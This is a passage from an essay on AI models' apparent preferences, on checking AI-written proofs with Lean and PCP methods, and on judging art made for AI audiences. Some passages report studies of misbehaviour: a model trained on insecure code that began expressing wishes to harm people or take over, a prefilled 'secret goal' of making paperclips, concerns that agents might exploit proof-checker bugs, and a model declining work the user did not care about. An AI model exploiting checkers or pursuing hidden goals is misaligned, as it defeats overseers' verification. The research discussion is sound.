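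When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the emoji or the silence. A system that wanted the blissful state for its own sake would presumably have kept talking until it got there, unless it didn't know what was coming. So the experiment is better evidence of an interest in consciousness than of a wish for bliss.

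### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete the one it preferred. These choices determined each task's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's. The average rating of opt-out options, such as "Do nothing", served as a neutral baseline. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2 percent rated below this baseline, compared with 7.9 percent of tasks with a positive impact. The model favoured being told to do anything it wished and slightly favoured easy tasks. It had no consistent preference for any topic or type of task, although several of its highest-rated tasks were creative, such as writing a short poem about a philosophical concept.

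A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seems to have had more definite tastes. For its system card (April 2026), Anthropic tested the model's preferences among 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real requests. Another model scored each task on qualities such as difficulty, from 0 for a one-word answer to 10 for research. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model in the comparison. The difficult tasks also tended to be new and complex, so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones.

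The favourite tasks of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, included proving that there are infinitely many primes. Mythos Preview leaned towards philosophical and futuristic projects, such as inventing languages and civilisations. Anthropic then varied the tasks to find out what made them attractive. Mythos Preview liked inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as inventing languages, but it was much less keen on a language task that asked only for a simple vocabulary list. It seems to have valued novelty and complexity, whatever the subject. In a choice between two of Claude Opus 4's favourite tasks, it preferred designing an art installation about a non-human animal's senses to writing a guide to a cheap water filter, although it judged the filter more useful.

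People can easily understand these tastes, since many would also rather invent a language than compile a vocabulary list. None of the results suggests a special attachment to mathematics.

### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, then fitted a score for each outcome to each model's choices. The scores matched the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, so the larger models' preferences were more coherent in this sense. If a model prefers poems to proofs, proofs to recipes and recipes to poems, no set of scores can match all three choices.

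A model's answers may be coherent and still depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic repeated the Mythos Preview experiment with different wordings, for example asking which task seemed most enjoyable. Most of the new rankings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The exception was the ranking of tasks by helpfulness, which correlated at only 0.48 with the model's ordinary preferences. This suggests that the model's ordinary choices were not just estimates of what would help the user.

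Another experiment gave less stable results. Anthropic asked the model to choose between a change to its own situation that it had previously suggested and saving a user several hours of work. It chose the change 59 percent of the time when the question was neutral, but more than 80 percent when the question was attributed to Anthropic's model welfare team. Rewording the question without changing who seemed to be asking had less effect, and the model disagreed with its own majority answer only 8 percent of the time. A person might also answer more frankly when asked by someone responsible for their welfare, but they might equally say what they thought that person wanted to hear.

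A model's stated preferences may also differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The model's stated preferences among tasks were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This is in some tension with Anthropic's own finding that the model chose difficult tasks. The two groups used different tests and different versions of the model, so either result might apply only to the test and version used.

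Eleos also found a preference that would not show up in ordinary use. Mythos Preview wrote relentlessly cheerful corporate prose without protest when told to, but often declined if it learnt that the user didn't care whether the work got done.

On the prediction test, these results give some reason to credit the model with aims. Mythos Preview's dislike of harmful tasks is a good guide to what it will do, but its claim to like complex tasks is a poor one. There is less evidence on the steering test. Anthropic found an internal pattern that was active on intellectual tasks with many parts and correlated with the model's ratings at 0.47, but the correlation doesn't show that the pattern steered the model's choices.

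### Eighteen agents without a task

An agent choosing between two tasks has limited freedom, because someone else wrote both. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) instead told agents, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each agent could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. Whenever an agent finished a response, the program started it again with its earlier messages and thoughts. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten of these cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three groups.

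| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 (a model from OpenAI) reviewed what it knew about ant colonies and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. It derived equations for a small case and wrote a simulation, which it couldn't run, but it found four bugs by reasoning through the code. This run contains the most mathematics of those Szeider describes in detail, but o3 did the mathematics for the sake of the algorithm.

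Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send the operator a message about predictability. It instead began by rereading its notes about itself, and it called the failed prediction a "fascinating result". Claude Opus 4.1 started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its planks have all been replaced, and then discussed Gödel's theorems, which show that formal proof has limits. When the operator questioned the connection, the model admitted a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections".

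Three models did the same kind of thing in all three runs, which suggests a stable tendency. However, three runs are few, and Szeider set the models to be nearly deterministic, which could make repeated runs more alike. That setting can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 also had it and did a different kind of thing each time.

The set-up may have influenced what the agents did. The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles, an obvious invitation to wonder about its existence. The operator may have influenced them too. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic.

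No agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is slight evidence against their having ambitious final aims, since more computing power or time would help with almost any such aim. But the agents could only write notes and send messages, so they had little opportunity to seek either.

### Imitation, feedback and character

Szeider thinks that training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of these patterns. People have written a lot about machines that wonder whether they are conscious, and a model asked to continue the story of an AI with nothing to do might well continue it that way. Imitation can even produce an apparently sinister aim. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe asking Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They had already written the beginning of its private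 reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded it.

Imitation alone doesn't explain why the models differed. Companies train their models on broadly similar text, yet GPT-5 always built projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. Feedback between similar speakers doesn't explain the difference either, because it can strengthen a tendency but the tendency has to come from somewhere else. In *Claude Finds God*, Jake Eaton, who interviewed two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, described the conversations between copies of Claude as "some sort of feedback loop". If each message were 10 percent more effusive than the one before, the language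 would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns. This could explain how a polite greeting leads to thousands of spirals, and why the copies that stopped after seven turns never got that far. But Szeider's agents also read their own earlier output at every cycle, and GPT-5 and o3 responded with more project work.

In Anthropic's tests, copies of Claude Opus 4 also reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety evaluations, where the model had a specific task or role. In one, it started by planning a criminal network and ended with Zen sayings. So the tendency did not depend on an invitation to talk freely with another copy.

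Much of it may come from the character that developers train a model to have. Anthropic says in Claude's written constitution that Claude's moral status is uncertain. When Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's remarks about its uncertain experiences back to the training data, it often found material about Claude's character. Eleos also concluded that the model's statements about itself closely reflected the constitution. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, seems to have "learned to give approved answers" to questions about itself.

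A trained preference can still be real. People learn many of their tastes from parents and teachers, and a pianist brought up on Bach can still love his music. But a model's preference is real only if it steers the model's choices, not just how the model describes itself. Eleos found that models' reported preferences don't always match their choices, which suggests that, at least for harmless tasks, some of their apparent preferences are only descriptions.

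### A character or something behind it

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer a more general account, the *persona selection model*, which combines imitation with training. To predict human writing well, a language model has to work out what the people in it believe and want. For example, it may have to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. During its first stage of training, the model learns to simulate a huge range of such characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

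The account explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. On this account, the model changed because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. The broader change did not occur when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing bad code on request is little evidence of bad character.

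The main rival is the "Shoggoth" hypothesis that the network plays the Assistant to serve its own aims. An intermediate position, which Marks and colleagues call the router view, is that a simple mechanism selects which character the model plays. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism might switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

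These views lead to different expectations about strange aims. If all of a model's apparent wants belong to the Assistant, its aims should resemble those of people and fictional characters. Dangerous aims would come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, and even a bizarre aim would probably be one that some human author had already described, as with the paperclips. A hidden agent could want something with no parallel in human writing, and talking to the Assistant might reveal nothing about it. A router's aim would also come from outside the Assistant and belong to no character, but it would be easy to guess from what the developers had rewarded.

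Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin. If it landed heads, the model would calculate the chance of rolling seven with two dice, and if tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, it consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome the Assistant preferred, whereas the same network before its later training typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

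This result counts against the view that the network only predicts what a neutral observer would expect. It doesn't show a hidden agent, because the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. Even if there is an agent, it showed the Assistant's own preference. The choice was also between easy arithmetic and mass murder, so the result mainly reflects an aversion to harm. A choice between two harmless tasks, one mathematical and one artistic, would reveal more about the model's preferences.

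Other evidence counts against a strong version of the Shoggoth hypothesis. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversational format, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued it. Marks and colleagues say that models typically show no sign of coherent goals outside conversations. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that an agent with a reason to hide would behave the same way, but the hypothesis would then be very hard to test from behaviour alone.

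The persona account may also become less accurate. Programs that learnt chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning became goal-directed without human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give language models more opportunity to become goal-directed in this way, particularly in settings unlike anything in human writing, such as interpreting genomic data or running hundreds of factories. They had not noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training.

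### What these studies could have missed

All the pursuits in these studies are ones that people also take up, such as discussing consciousness, designing algorithms and inventing languages. The design of the studies made any other result very unlikely. Mythos Preview could choose only among tasks that someone had described in words, which ruled out any aim that words cannot express. Szeider sorted his runs into groups that a human reader could name, and his agents could act only by writing.

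Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about studying models' internal representations. Researchers usually start with a human category, such as deception or refusal, and search for the representation that matches it. This method efficiently finds what models share with us but leaves the rest largely unexplored. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their own evidence. Representations that a model keeps from its first stage of training may be easier to interpret than those it develops later, so the ones researchers can interpret may make the model look more human than it is.

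Even the published transcripts could contain a pursuit that nobody has recognised. If o3 had also kept the number of letters in each of its notes prime, as the imagined writer of business reports does, readers would still have described the run as a project about ants.

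## Checking a proof without understanding it

If an AI announced that it had settled P versus NP, people would know exactly what it was claiming, even if nobody could follow its proof. What else they gained would depend on the answer. The AI might prove that P and NP differ, or that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot decide the question. It might also prove that P equals NP, either by producing a fast algorithm that people could use or without giving them a practical method.

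### What each answer would give people

The expected answer is that P and NP differ, and in November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he was 96 percent confident of it. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic reported refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point after they proved that VP and VNP differ.

A proof that P ≠ NP would change little in practice. It would not show that encryption is safe, because the particular problems behind today's codes might still have shortcuts, as Basu and Sabin point out. Nor would it stop AI from doing well on many hard problems that people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow argues that we already get most of the good consequences of P = NP while our codes stay unbroken. Since people would gain little beyond the proof itself,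 anyone who couldn't follow it would need some other reason to believe it.

A usable algorithm would be much easier to test. Suppose someone gives it 120 forty-digit numbers and a target, and a second later it names a subset that adds up to the target. Anyone could check that answer by adding the numbers. After enough successes on problems that defeat every other method, people would trust the algorithm without having read it, although no number of successes would prove that it is fast on every input. Its negative answers would be harder to trust, because a report that no subset works doesn't come with a sum to check.

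The algorithm might also help people understand a million-page argument. It could find formal proofs of reasonable length, so people could ask it for a readable version, though such a version might not exist.

A proof that P equals NP could also be useless in practice. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as fast in theory, but on an input of ten symbols it would need 10^100 steps. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". A proof might also show that a fast method exists without providing one. Work by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour implies that there is a fast test for whether a network can be laid out in space with no knotted loops, but their theorem doesn't give the test.

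### Levin's search

For problems like subset sum, people already have an explicit algorithm that would be fast in theory if P equals NP. Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It works as follows:

1. List every possible computer program, starting with the shortest.
2. Run them all in turns, giving each program a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of its length.
3. Whenever a program prints a selection of numbers, check that they come from the input and add up to the target.
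4. Print the first selection that passes, and stop.

Most of the programs are gibberish, and the check rejects their output. But if P equals NP, some program on the list quickly finds a subset whenever one exists. If that program is L bits long, it gets about one step in every 2^L, so the whole search takes roughly 2^L times as long as the program would take alone. That factor doesn't depend on the length of the input, and theorists ignore constant factors when they call a method fast.

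The search is impractical because a program of only 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, would slow it by a factor of about 10^301. It also never stops if no subset adds up to the target.

Levin's search shows that people could have a fast method without knowing it. The search prints only correct answers, but nobody would have to know why the program that found them worked. If someone proved that P equals NP without naming an algorithm, the proof would establish that the search is fast in theory, without changing anything in it.

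An AI might show that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute that P equals NP. The search could still be fast in that case, but the axioms could never prove it. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved a similar result for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and some philosophers have concluded that the hypothesis is neither true nor false. That would be harder to believe about P versus NP, which concerns only what ordinary programs do with finite inputs. Cohen's method wouldn't work for P versus NP because it leaves every fact about whole numbers unchanged. An AI would need a new idea, and its proof would have to assume that the axioms are consistent.

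### How Lean checks a proof

Human referees had trouble with very long proofs well before AI wrote any. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. A panel of twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 percent sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a machine check the whole proof, which took until 2014.

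A program that does this kind of checking is a *proof assistant*, and the one behind most of the AI proofs of 2026 is Lean. A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone first has to define "even", here as n = k + k for some whole number k. The statement is then that if m and n are even, so is m + n. The proof uses the definition to write m as a + a and n as b + b, and takes a + b as the k for m + n. The remaining step, (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b), follows from facts in the Mathlib library about reordering sums.

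An author can write this in a couple of lines and leave the reordering to an automatic routine. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, expands those lines into a complete argument in a minimal language, in which every step names the rule it uses. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks each step. For example, if a step concludes B from A, the kernel confirms that the argument already contains a proof of A and a proof that A implies B. If a mistake in the elaborator produces a faulty argument, the kernel will reject it. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

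The kernel does the same kind of work whether a proof has ten lines or ten million. A brilliant mathematician might persuade a tired referee that a missing step is obvious, but the kernel rejects a proof with a missing step however clever its author is.

### What people still have to read

The kernel would also accept proofs that rely on a bad definition. If someone had defined n as even when n = k for some whole number k, every number would be even, and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to demonstrate such tricks. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counts as a prime number. Three of the tricks passed every automatic check and could be found only by reading the statement and definitions.

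A claim about P versus NP could go wrong in a less obvious way. Solving subset sum with a table of reachable totals can require up to 10^40 entries for a forty-digit target. Suppose a file's definition of "fast" let the number of steps grow as a power of the target itself rather than a power of its number of digits. The table method would count as fast, and Lean would correctly accept a theorem saying so. Since subset sum is NP-complete, a reader who saw only the theorem's name might think the AI had proved that P equals NP.

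The part that people have to read is short. Xataka notes that the Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, although that line relies on other definitions that experts had to vet. A statement of P versus NP would need definitions of a program, a step and the length of an input, which would probably fill a few pages at most.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena project to teach mathematicians Lean, proposed four questions to ask about any AI-written proof. The table shows how people answered them for Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

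| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | They used the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

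The proof has about 17 million lines, and the two communities certified it one day after Alpöge released it. One of the independent checkers finished in only 28 minutes. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they depend on no other unproved assumptions.

People had good reason to use more than one checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is sound, as mathematicians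 already do.

### Checking a proof in a few random places

Some proofs may be too long even for a computer to read in full. In the early 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which shows that a computer can check a proof without reading all of it. A program first rewrites the formal proof in a special format whose length is at most a fixed power of the original length. In each test, the checker reads a few bits at random positions, and the number of bits doesn't depend on the length of the original proof. The checker always accepts a correct proof in this format, and if the statement is false, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time.

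If each test misses an error at most half the time, the chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Sampling would work much less well on an ordinary proof. If one line in 17 million is wrong, reading twenty random lines finds it about once in 850,000 attempts. The special format has to spread every error widely. For example, suppose one bit is wrong in a record of a million bits. The record can be converted into a list with one entry for every possible selection of positions, showing whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The wrong bit belongs to half of all selections, so half of the entries are wrong, and comparing one random entry with its correct value would reveal the error half the time.

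This new record would have 2^1,000,000 entries, too many to write down. The constructions behind the theorem use far shorter records. They also let the checker test whether the entries are consistent with one another. The checker needs this test because a cheat could make up entries that don't belong to any such record, and the checker has no correct copy to compare them with.

The guarantee depends on the checker's random choices, not on the honesty or ability of whoever wrote the proof. Even a superintelligent AI could not beat it if it had to commit to its proof before the checker chose where to look. People would still have to read the statement being proved and its definitions. Programs that use these ideas to produce very short proofs usually also rely on cryptography, which a practical algorithm for NP problems might break.

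Nobody needed the PCP theorem to check the Riemann proof, because computers could read all of it. But the theorem shows that someone can be almost certain of a result without understanding it. For example, a reader could become almost sure that P and NP differ after seeing a few hundred bits of a proof, without learning anything about why.

### Why mathematicians want more than certainty

The geometer William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that mathematicians' work is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He had learnt this from his own career. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. He thought he had given them results without enough of the background they needed to think as he did.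 When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and others found plenty to do.

Thurston also discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries, and a computer confirmed that none of these could occur in such a map. Thurston thought the controversy over this proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which removed any remaining doubt but did little to explain why the theorem is true.

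Mathematicians could follow the plan of Appel and Haken's proof, but there is less to follow in a 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek. They asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Anyone can check a successful colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, but ruling out all 2^7825 colourings of the longer list took a proof of about 200 terabytes, or a hundred billion pages at 2,000 characters a page. The program divided the possibilities cleverly and eliminated them, and nobody knows a deeper reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

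An author can also claim an understanding that other experts can't confirm. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released more than 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that when a + b = c and the numbers share no factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. For 5 + 27 = 32, this product is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at a crucial step. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory, and in 2021 his own institute's journal published the papers.

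No mechanical check settled the dispute, because Mochizuki had not written his argument in a form that a kernel could check. An overview by Lean (2026) lists his theory among mathematical projects in the language but doesn't mark it as completed. If someone tries to write out the disputed step, either the kernel will accept it or the attempt will show which statement is missing.

In 2020 Scholze, unsure about one of his own theorems, challenged Lean's users to check it. According to the same overview, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it, and made only minor corrections. So people can check a proof step by step, and even improve it, before they understand it as a whole.

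### The AI proofs of 2026

OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports that the company used about 10,000 agents, some looking for a proof and others for a counterexample. They reached an answer in about 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown said, "The paper is not written for humans." He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

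On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to some problems. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians did not endorse the results.

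A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. By then, three papers had been retracted from OpenAI's repository over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is some evidence that formalisation matters, but nobody had yet systematically asked Buzzard's four questions about the papers that did have code. So by mid-November most of the release was neither refuted nor properly confirmed.

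One of the October proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but gave him no clear idea of why the result was true. He told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes Marcus du Sautoy, who was much happier. AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he said he would probably have died without knowing the answer otherwise. Both reactions are reasonable, since du Sautoy wanted to know whether his conjecture was true, while Kim needed an argument he could build on.

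In 1993, the mathematician Ronald Graham told John Horgan, for an article called "The Death of Proof", that it would be very discouraging if a computer confirmed the Riemann hypothesis with a proof nobody would be able to understand. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but also found it "slightly unsatisfying". Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

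The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These are sensible ways to catch mistakes in a proof that people have to read, but they fit less well when nobody seriously doubts that the proof is correct. The wait might still give people time to understand it.

Lean also can't check how anyone found a proof, or whether it is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how OpenAI researchers claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They withdrew the claim after it emerged that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. A kernel would have accepted those solutions even though they weren't new. OpenAI also said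 that a single agent had produced nearly all of the 722 manuscripts from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who verified the Riemann proof, advises treating such claims as unverified until people can replicate them.

The November proofs that VP and VNP differ are the closest that AI has publicly come to P versus NP. NDTV reports that Anthropic's documentation said, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Yet within a day Aaronson could describe its general shape. The proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI both first compress a calculation in a highly non-trivial way, then use diagonalisation, the kind of argument Cantor used to show that no numbered list contains every property. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written the next day, Aaronson said that understanding the new solutions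 might take years, but that he now assumed any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise. He also felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was "not far".

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Rumours had spread the previous weekend that Anthropic could quickly factor large numbers and so break much of the world's encryption. The company instead announced an attack on a code that is not widely used, and the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

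None of these proofs has yet turned out to be permanently beyond human understanding. The Riemann proof had been available for less than two weeks when Maynard noted that no human fully understood it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already drafted an explanation for his colleagues. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, who supervises Kim, sees the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. In another case, people already understand the AI's argument. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas and that they had then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

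## Judging art made for an audience one does not belong to

A program can confirm a proof that nobody understands, because a proof is correct whenever every step follows a rule. Nobody has such rules for poems or paintings. In early eighteenth-century France, literary theorists called *les géomètres* hoped to make criticism as rigorous as mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) recounts that philosophers of taste replied that people sense beauty instead of deducing it. Jean-Baptiste Dubos pointed out that people judge a ragout by tasting it, not by working out the proportions of its ingredients. Kant wrote that he would cover his ears if someone cited critics' rules to prove that a poem he found disappointing was beautiful.

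These philosophers still saw a use for reasoning. Hume held that a reader may need a lot of it to grasp a complicated work. But grasping a work comes before judging it, and someone who understands every line of a poem may still find it dull. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Sibley argued in a series of articles from 1959 that no rules or conditions govern aesthetic concepts. For example, a thin, curving outline might make one vase graceful and another feeble.

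A program can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines, or count the bits that Schmidhuber's formula would reward. Finding out whether the high-scoring poems are any good still requires asking readers, and if the poems were meant for machines, it is not obvious which readers to ask.

### Hume's critics

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), accepts that beauty exists in the mind, not in the object, but denies that everyone's taste is equally good. His standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound judgement, notice fine detail, know the art well, have compared many works and put their prejudices aside. He illustrates the ability to notice detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

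Hume says that a critic reading a speech from another age or nation must put himself in the situation of the people it addressed. A human critic could do part of this for an AI audience by learning what its members know and which earlier works they have encountered. But Hume bases his standard of taste on what pleases people because of how human minds are built. Where two people differ in their "internal frame" and neither is at fault, he thinks no standard can decide between them. His example is a reader who may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. A person and an AI could differ far more than that reader differs from his younger self.

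Hume remarks that every creature has a sound and a defective state, and that only the sound state can supply a standard of taste. He was thinking of people with fever or jaundice, but by the same reasoning the qualified critics of machine art may be machines in good working order, if machines respond to art at all. A human with excellent judgement and years of practice might still lack the sense needed to judge it.

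People could still test AI critics whose perceptions they don't share. In Hume's story, two wine tasters were mocked for detecting leather and iron until a key on a leather thong was found in the barrel. Researchers could similarly change one small detail in a work and see whether AI critics noticed without being told. This would test the critics' discernment, but not whether the work deserved their praise. Agreement among critics would also be some evidence, although a thousand copies of one model would count as only one critic, and separately trained models might agree because they had learnt from the same human writing. Hume put particular trust in lasting admiration, such as Homer's reputation, which had survived two thousand years of changes in religion, government and language. It would be a comparable sign if very different AI systems kept returning to the same work.

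### Walton's guernicas

Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) explains how even a good critic can misjudge a work by placing it in the wrong category. *Standard* features count towards a work's belonging to a category, as flatness does for paintings. *Variable* features, such as a painting's particular colours, make no difference to whether it belongs. *Contra-standard* features, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, count against its belonging. Viewers tend to take the standard features for granted and respond to the variable ones.

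Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* on surfaces moulded like relief maps. Its members would pay little attention to the colours and shapes, since every guernica has them, but would notice at once that Picasso's version is flat. The picture seems violent and disturbing to us, but it might seem "cold, stark, lifeless" to them, or perhaps restful or dull.

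Walton doesn't conclude that both reactions are right. He thinks a work really has the aesthetic properties that it appears to have when people perceive it in the correct category. Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, lists the four considerations he uses to identify that category:

- The work has many of the category's standard features.
- It is better, or more pleasing, when people perceive it in that category.
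- Its maker intended or expected people to perceive it that way.
- The maker's society already recognised the category.

Daniel Nathan objected that a work's own features are usually enough to show which category it belongs to. He argued that a sensitive critic could have worked out from the music alone that Schoenberg's early twelve-tone pieces belonged to a new one. Walton replied that any work fits countless categories. Stravinsky's *The Owl and the Pussycat* fits one defined partly by a piece's first, seventeenth and twenty-first intervals, and it would be preposterous to listen to it that way. Walton's reply has more force when the maker is an AI. A human critic can dismiss that category because it is useless to human listeners, but she can't assume it would be useless to an AI.

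Knowing the right category is not enough either, because Walton held that perceiving works in a category is a skill people normally learn from many examples. Madeleine Ransom points out in *“Categories of Art” at 50*, a symposium Dan Cavedon-Taylor introduced in 2020, that nobody can see Picasso's painting as a guernica, because there are no guernicas to practise on.

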